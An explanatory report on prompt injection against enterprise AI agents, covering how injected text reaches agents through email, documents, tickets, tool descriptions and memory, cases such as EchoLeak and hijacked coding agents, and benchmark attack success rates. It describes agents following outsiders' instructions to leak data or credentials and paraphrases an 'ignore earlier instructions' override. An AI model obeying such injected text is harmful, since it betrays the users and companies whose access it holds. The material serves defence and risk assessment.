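# Prompt injection against enterprise AI agents and the inspection of model traffic

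## What is prompt injection, and why is it hard to prevent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone with no authority over the software places instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a CV, and the model follows them. Companies now connect language models to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, so an injected instruction can make the software forward a file or alter a contract, as well as give a wrong answer. Many companies try to stop these attacks by scanning their models' inputs and outputs, in some cases with network equipment that decrypts the traffic. How much scanning can achieve depends on why the attack works, which depends on what a language model receives.

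### What a model receives at each step

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the sequence and repeats the computation to build a reply. The model keeps no memory between replies, so the application has to supply everything relevant each time. This input is called the context. It opens with the system prompt, in which the application's developer sets out the task and the rules. The user's request follows, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any tool outputs, meaning the text or data that a tool returns, such as an email, a search result or a database record. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that in larger systems the context also includes stored state and messages from other agents.

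An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. Suppose an employee asks an agent to check a supplier's latest invoice against the order. The application sends the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools and the request. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the call is a mailbox search for the supplier's name. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the resulting email to the context. The model then processes the entire context again, including the email, and produces its next call, perhaps a lookup in the order database. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

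By that point the context contains text that an outsider wrote and that probably no employee has looked at. Agents are meant to run without continuous human intervention, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The outsider's text also shares a channel with the rest of the model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes that input as a single stream of tokens, with tags marking which parts came from the system prompt, the user or a tool.

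### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the user message. For example, a visitor to a translation service can submit a "text to translate" that tells the model to do something else. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a task. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions.

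Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, in which a model's user tries to get a result that its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for making a drug. The software developer Simon Willison objected to this confusion in a March 2024 post (Willison, 2024). Under the post's definitions, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters within the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only when that application joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text.

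Sources still differ on which borderline cases count as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes most direct injection. Ye and colleagues use it more broadly, including jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a more trusted source. For a company, the useful distinction is whose access the attacker uses. An employee who jailbreaks the office assistant misuses their own access, while an outsider who plants instructions in an invoice gets the use of an innocent employee's access. The second case matters most for enterprise agents.

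Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside had shown the translation trick on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term, which the user had posted on 13 May 2022. The indirect form entered the research literature in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that everyone had so far assumed the attacker was the person typing. They argued that once an application retrieves outside documents, the line between data and instructions blurs, and an attacker can reach other people's systems remotely.

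### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. To find a user by name, a carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor typed in the name field into a fixed SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add their own command, which the database then runs.

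Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up. In 2022 Willison hoped for similar "parameterized prompts" that would keep instructions and data in separate slots. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but attacks placed in the input still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

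*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, gives the fullest official explanation of why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications tended to treat the two attacks as the same kind of problem. He considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix must exist.

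His example is a recruitment system. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the application adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has executed data as an instruction, and so far the case looks just like SQL injection.

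A database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query works because it enforces this existing distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes both the scoring instruction and the CV. A sentence in the CV that reads like an order can therefore shift the prediction just as a sentence in the system prompt can. The model also has to interpret the CV to score it, whereas a database can look up a name without interpreting it.

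David C lists the main defences then under research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and marking the data as data. He says all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

Training is the most developed of these. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the language models of its day to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, even a stranger's, and proposed ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI now ranks system messages highest, followed by the developer, the user and then tools, according to its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely. The rule starts with all possible replies and goes through the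 ranks from highest to lowest. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining replies that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless this would leave none, in which case it ignores that rank's instructions.

The rule alone leaves a gap because it settles conflicts, and an injected instruction need not conflict with anything. A line in an invoice that asks for a copy of the reply to go to one more address contradicts neither the developer nor the user. OpenAI's published rules address this gap by giving tool outputs no authority to instruct by default, as *When Context Gets Root* notes. But a model learns such rules from training examples, and nothing in the computation enforces them. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of a text more from its style than from its tag. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role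 labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

### How far the argument reaches

Because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, no one can guarantee that they will resist every prompt injection. This does not establish how often attacks succeed, though people who cite the NCSC's argument can easily confuse the two claims.

The mathematical versions of the argument show the gap between them. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model that turns trusted and untrusted text into vectors in the same space. They ask how well any procedure could tell, from a vector alone, which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally common, the smallest achievable error is

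$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error, so perfect separation is impossible. The size of the error is another matter. A distance of 0.9 gives five mistakes in a hundred, and a distance of 0.998 gives one in a thousand.

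The proof also relies on an assumption at its most important step. A word taken in isolation has the same vector in an instruction as in a document, so the overlap is certain at the input. Deeper in the network, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, including tags, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The assumption is plausible given how models behave, but it leaves open the possibility that engineers could make the overlap very small. Pant and colleagues say their result does not make all defences equally ineffective, and they exclude designs in which a separate mechanism outside the model authorises its actions.

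*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit for wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. If a wrapper treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it cannot make every output safe, because at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe must pass through unchanged. The theorem concerns these borderline prompts and does not cover systems that reject some inputs, as many commercial scanners do.

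Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built a distinction between instructions and data into several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They changed the first stage of each model so that a word gets one vector when it belongs to an instruction and a rotated version of that vector when it belongs to data. The application decides which is which, and an outsider's text cannot change its own label. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples, with no training against attacks. Averaged across models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Designers can therefore add the marker that present models lack, and doing so reduced successful attacks in these tests. Some attacks still succeeded because the rotation marks words as data without preventing them from influencing the output.

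Training alone can also make a model much more likely to follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, using an attacking model that kept adapting to it. In later tests by people who also adapted their attempts, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%.

These results are compatible with the NCSC's position, which is about whether prevention can be certain, but they are evidence against the view that defences are useless. How often current models follow injected instructions should be measured for each model. Even a low rate can be too high, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes two hundred has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

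OpenAI also does not expect a complete solution. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), though The Decoder noted that the company was optimistic about substantially reducing the real-world risk over time. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, a contributor to the software-security community OWASP, still described the problem as unsolved. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), he gave the same reason as the NCSC, that everything arrives as one sequence of tokens and no reliable mechanism enforces privileges within it.

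### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C replaces the SQL analogy with that of a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario involving a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

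Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check on whose authority it is acting. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no such repair for it. The model itself would have to judge whose request it is handling, and the attacker's text can sway that judgment. Where a model's output controls tools, the NCSC advises planning for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct control of those tools. If the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, the task may be a poor use for a language model. The joint guidance of 2026 is stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

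David C writes in the NCSC article that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". He tells buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Attackers also seem to have moved on from stock phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion that fraudsters use on people.

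The NCSC mainly recommends using conventional software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. It also wants developers and risk owners to know about the problem, and it supports marking outside content as data, while recognizing that this only makes attacks harder. It advises companies to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including everything that enters and leaves the model and every tool call. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the failed calls may be the company's earliest warning.

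## How do injected instructions reach a company's AI agents?

An outsider can inject instructions through any text that they can write and a company's agent will read, such as an email, a payment reference, a comment on a bug report or the description of a tool. The user may not have to do anything, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. The harm depends on what else the agent can access while the outsider's text is in its context.

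### One request from start to finish

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, studied injections in a simulated bank, with account profiles, transaction histories and tools for working with them. The places where they put injections included the notes that accompany transactions. A real finance department might run a similar agent. Suppose an employee asks it to match last week's incoming payments to open invoices and email a summary to the sales team. The agent then works through these steps:

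| Step | Text added to the context | Who wrote it | Where data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | System prompt, tool descriptions, the employee's request | The developer, the tools' makers, the employee | Nowhere yet |
| The agent fetches last week's payments | Amounts, payers' names, payment notes | The bank's software and every payer | Through any outgoing tool the agent calls next |
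| The agent looks up the matching invoices | Invoices and customer records | Staff, and customers who filled in parts of their own records | Through any outgoing tool the agent calls next |
| The agent emails the summary | A delivery confirmation | The mail software | Through the email's recipients, text and attachments |
| The agent answers the employee | Nothing further | | Through links or images in the answer |

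Anyone who knows the company's account number can get text to the agent by sending a small payment with a note. The agent has to read these notes because customers put their invoice numbers there. When it reads a note, the agent has not opened any customer records, but it has permission to open all of them. The note is still in the context when the model chooses who will receive the email.

Zhu and colleagues found that when agents in the simulated bank followed an injected instruction, they usually did so almost immediately after reading it. An employee who checks the agent's work at the end would therefore discover a fraudulent payment only after the money had been sent.

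### Email, documents and web pages

Anyone with an employee's email address can put text in that employee's mailbox, where an agent that searches and summarises mail will read it. The employee may not see all of that text, because text in the same colour as the background looks like blank space to a person, but software still extracts it. Criminals are testing this, according to *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on underground forums by Proofpoint, which sells email security.

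Outsiders can also send calendar invitations, and some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it. Older calendar scams needed the recipient to click a link, but an agent that summarises the day's meetings reads the agenda in an invitation even if nobody has opened it. Proofpoint found a criminal tool that generates invitations to exploit this.

Shared documents usually reach an agent through a retrieval store. The company splits its documents into passages and indexes them by meaning. When someone asks a question, the software adds the passages closest in meaning to the model's context, whether or not anyone has vouched for their authors. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Any employee with editing rights can add text to the store, and outsiders can do so indirectly when someone files their contract, CV or report there. Because the software selects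 passages by their similarity to the question, an attacker does not need to know who will ask or when, and a planted document can stay in the store for months before it is retrieved.

Ordinary malware scanning does little to catch injected instructions. Proofpoint shows a PDF of a plausible non-disclosure agreement that contains an injection. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, reported nothing wrong with it, which was correct in the sense that the file held no malicious code. Proofpoint was unsure whether an agent would process text at that place in the file, and treats the tool as an experiment.

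Web pages are the most open route, since anyone can publish one and agents read them whenever a task requires a search. Avoiding disreputable sites reduces the risk but does not remove it, because respectable sites also carry comments from visitors and content from advertisers that loads with the page. Proofpoint found criminals planning to put injections in advertisements, which they could do without the site owner's involvement.

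Images can carry instructions too, because many current models can read the words in them. An outsider could put an injection in a screenshot attached to a complaint or in a scanned invoice. Web images also have a written description, called alt text, which browsers normally hide but an agent may read as part of the page. In Proofpoint's example, the injection was in the advertisement's alt text.

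### Tickets, customer records and code

An AI support agent has to read messages from strangers to answer them. The risk is easy to recognise in a new ticket but harder to see in a customer record, which looks like internal data. Customers type their own names, company names and delivery notes into a web form, and the form's software copies these into the database. When an agent retrieves the record a year later, the record may not show which fields the customer wrote. A rule that treats the company's database as trusted would then treat the customer's text as trusted too.

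Software development also mixes public text with internal access. On a public code repository, anyone with an account can report a bug, comment on it or propose a change to the code (a pull request). Coding agents read these contributions to sort bug reports and review changes. The agents often run inside a build system, which tests and releases the software and holds passwords and access tokens for other services. An agent that reads a stranger's comment can therefore also have access to the company's credentials.

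### Tools, memory and other agents

Tool descriptions are outside text too when another organisation supplies the tool. Many companies now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and whoever runs the server writes both the descriptions and the results. The descriptions enter the context before the agent calls any tool, and they can affect a task that never uses the tool they describe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes a malicious server with hidden instructions in its descriptions as one of three main examples of threats peculiar to agents. The agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. Approving a server once is a weak safeguard if its operator can change the descriptions afterwards.

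Some agents save notes for use in later sessions. These notes look trustworthy because the agent wrote them, but it may have based them on something an outsider wrote. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. When several people share an agent, one of them can also be the attacker. In the MINJA experiment, which Chu cites, attackers planted records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. They had a 98.2% success rate, but that figure only covers planting the records, not whether they later did harm.

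The delay makes memory attacks hard to investigate, because the log of the harmful session contains no suspicious email or web page. It also makes them hard to measure. Chu classified 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark covering attacks that persist across sessions.

When several agents share a task, an outsider who can inject instructions into one of them may reach the others. For example, a research agent might read web pages and pass summaries to a second agent, which has access to the mailbox. Even if the company keeps the second agent off the web, a sentence from a web page can still reach it inside a summary and appear to come from the research agent. Chu warns that one compromised agent can in this way compromise a whole network of agents that trust each other.

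### Why private data, outside text and a way out are dangerous together

Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a means of sending data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without outside text the attacker cannot instruct the model. If the system cannot send data out, the model may still produce a bad answer, but the attacker never receives the data. The finance agent meets all three conditions through its access to customer records, payment notes and email.

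The ways data can leave an application are often hard to recognise. In the attacks that Willison describes, the injected instructions make the model put private data into the address of a link in its answer. When the user clicks the link, the browser sends the data to the attacker's server as part of the address. Willison had already seen variants of this attack in a dozen products. If an application loads images automatically, an image's address can carry data to the attacker without a click.

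A tool that only reads web pages can also send data, because the agent has to transmit a page's address to fetch it, and the site's owner can log whatever the address contains. An agent that can read both web pages and the mailbox therefore has access to outside text and private data, and a way to send that data out. It needs only two tools for this, neither of which can change anything, so a company that approves tools one at a time could easily miss the risk. Chu makes the more general point that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent had authority for each of them.

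Willison's combination explains data theft, but some other injection attacks don't require all of it. An agent that can make payments or delete files can do serious damage without reading private data or sending data to the attacker.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. Security researchers at Aim Labs found it and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

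The attack arrived in one email. Copilot used retrieval-augmented generation, so it could bring an outsider's email into the same context as confidential material. The injected instructions could then extract anything in that context without the employee clicking on or opening anything. Reddy and Gujral add in *EchoLeak* that the attacker did not need to log in, and that the attack got past both Microsoft's own prompt injection detector and a safeguard that removes links.

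Copilot also had strict permissions, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes. Such permissions control which files the assistant may open for an employee, but not whether a stranger's email may influence what it does with them. Aim Labs called the problem "LLM scope violation", meaning that low-privilege text had gained a connection to high-privilege data.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. By "real-world" they mean that the product was in commercial use, not that there were known victims. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, which lists no exploitation. CISA judged that the attack could be automated, so a criminal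 who had found it first could have tried it on many companies.

Later demonstrations concentrated on coding agents. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that text in a pull request's title or a comment could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent (AuthorityGate, 2026). All three ran system commands for the attacker and exposed credentials from the build system.

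The stolen credentials could leave through GitHub itself, according to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*. The agent could post them in a comment or a code change, where the attacker could read them. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers, as many companies do to prevent data theft, would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to connect to GitHub and the attacker needed no other server.

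In July 2026 the same weakness turned up in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing the work on it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden injections there could manipulate a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions. A developer typically belongs to several projects, some more confidential than others. If the agent can open everything the developer can, someone who can write in the least confidential project may be able to obtain data from the others.

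### Attacks and injections in real use

In the most recent case, the injected instructions came through a cloud provider's official tool, not from a researcher or a criminal. At the start of December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an AI agent with the command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider. After about an hour of normal use, some of his queries began to return a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained requests for information the queries did not require: the computer's login name, its public internet address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's current task, instructions and available tools.

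To rule out an impostor, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have let someone alter the traffic on the way. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but on 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said it had meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that a high rate of requests had triggered the response. The claim about the request rate does not fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the response as long as it carried the tool's identifier.

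ZengLeiPro did not supply the information, and there is no sign that anyone's agent did. Alibaba Cloud promised to use such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning them as prompts. The Hacker News notes that a valid certificate proves where a response came from, but not that its instructions are safe to follow. The case also complicates the usual advice to connect agents only to reputable suppliers. Alibaba Cloud is a large company with a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, but that gave it no authority to tell a customer's agent to disclose its instructions.

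Attackers have also used injections against software projects. According to the blogger astral100, an attacker opened an issue (a bug report or request) in the repository of Cline, an AI coding assistant, on 28 January 2026. The blogger sums up the incident as one bot installing another. Anyone with an account on the site can open an issue, so attackers need few resources to target a product that other developers install on their own machines.

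### How common and how sophisticated are real attacks?

Individual cases don't show how common prompt injection is. The broadest attempt to estimate its frequency is a search of the public web that Google published in April 2026. The researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages. They first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, and finally checked the results by hand. They needed the later stages because most initial matches were harmless, many of them articles and research papers about prompt injection.

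Many of the remaining injections were mild. Some site owners had left pranks to change an assistant's tone, while others wanted AI summaries to include useful context or recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of the injections seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

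Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that is only three months, and the base seems to have been small. The archive also omits most social media and any site that requires a login. Google's finding of low sophistication also needs some caution, because its search began with well-known phrases and would mostly find attackers who use them. Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual attacks. The security company Forcepoint reported injections on live websites in the same week, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* indicates that Forcepoint's search also relied on familiar wording.

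*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, gives a more alarming impression. The team found 22 different techniques for injecting instructions on live websites, and one page that contained 24 attempts, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The attackers wanted, among other things, to trigger unauthorised transactions and obtain sensitive information. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a list of techniques shows the variety of attempts but little about how many there are or how often they succeed.

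One of the injections Unit 42 found did have a clear criminal purpose. The operators of a scam page tried to get it approved by including instructions for the AI systems that review advertisements. They had an obvious financial reason to attack a company's automated checks.

Proofpoint found criminals advertising software that generates injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The advertisements do not prove that anyone has bought the software or that it works. Proofpoint says criminals have so far shifted less towards attacking AI systems than many security leaders expected, and suggests they have little reason to change while deceiving people remains so effective. This assessment is more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and has no commercial motive to play the threat down.

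Proofpoint and Google both expect this to change. Google argues that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its benefits, and that in the past injections were difficult and hijacked systems were often unreliable in carrying out the attacker's instructions. Agents have since become more capable, and so more valuable as targets, while attackers have begun to automate their own work with agents. Web scans may be a poor way to track this change, because injections in companies' mailboxes, ticket queues and private repositories do not appear in a public archive. An attacker who wants a particular company's data also has more reason to send the company an email than to publish a web page and wait.

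## How often do current models obey injected instructions?

The newest published results for leading models range from 0.1% of attempts to more than half, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Both ends of it belong to one model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, reports that 0.1% of single attempts succeeded on a benchmark of known attacks, while a specially trained attacking program succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against coding agents. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model.)

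PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, tested several newer models. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What the percentages count

Researchers measure an attack success rate by running an agent through test scenarios. In each scenario, they give the agent a realistic task and place an injection in something it will read while doing the task. They count the attack as a success if the agent takes a harmful action they specified in advance, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

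The same injection can fail on one run and work on the next, because a model's output is partly random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives this as the reason for measuring success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The figure for ten attempts is the chance that at least one of the ten works.

For its own tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two figures can differ widely. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Quoting only one figure can make the same result look mild or alarming.

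### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best comparison between developers comes from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped to build it. The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which participants write injections against leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked well across different models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent operates a graphical screen as a person would. The attacker always tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as steal private data, delete files or make a payment.

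The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in July 2026 to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by September. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded on the first attempt and within 15 attempts.

| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
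| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, except the Fable 5 figure, which is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic. For most of the others, between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts.

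The 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% in July and had more than doubled by September. By then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun testing with its misuse filters switched on, which pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic found that this handover made no real difference to Fable 5.1's score, so the new attacks are the more likely cause. The July figure measured Opus 5's resistance to attacks collected in early 2026, and it was out of date within a few months.

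Anthropic has a commercial interest in the table, which its own models lead, but the test conditions do not seem to favour them. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection. It tested rival models through the public services for those models, which may include such safeguards.

Anthropic leaves out of the table any model that competition participants had attacked directly, because people tailor their attacks to the model in front of them and those models therefore score worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in the table benefits from having faced attacks written for other models, whereas a criminal can practise on the model the victim uses.

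The lowest scores are also based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's 0.1% reflects five successes in 7,124 runs, so a few better attacks could double it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

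$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, this formula's prediction is close to the measured success rate after ten attempts but much too high after a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan test. From that rate, the formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

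The prediction is too high because scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%. After ten attempts the attacker would have succeeded in about 34% of scenarios, and after a hundred in 63%, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Real scenarios surely vary more gradually than this, but any mixture of easy and hard ones makes the result lower than the formula predicts, because the attacker tends to succeed in the easy scenarios first and later attempts are mostly against the hard ones. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, and one who does learn could succeed more often than it predicts.

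Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a more extreme example. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against it in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the reported success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If the February test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them.

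The figure that matters to a company depends on the attacker. Someone who wants that company's data in particular will keep trying, so what matters is the success rate after many attempts. Someone who will take any victim can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. The expected number of victims is then the number of inboxes multiplied by the single-attempt rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. That is one victim at a rate of 0.1%, and 31 at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%. An ordinary criminal's email would probably succeed less often, since Gray Swan chose its attacks for their effectiveness.

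### Coding, computer use, browsers and connectors

Anthropic also tests its models separately in different kinds of work. For coding and computer use it employs Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then lets it make 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. The browser test has 110 environments with ten attempts in each, and its attacks come from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7. These are the September results, as shares of all attempts:

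| Setting | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

Coding looks like the most dangerous setting here and computer use the safest, but the Gray Swan benchmark puts those two in the opposite order. Attackers there succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company therefore can't conclude that one kind of agent is safe and another is not, because the results depend heavily on which attacks the testers prepared for each.

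Tool use is the closest match to an office agent that reads mail and customer records through connectors, so the 0.0% is encouraging for systems like the finance agent described earlier. But that figure comes only from the fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic's table of results against Shade has no equivalent row for connectors.

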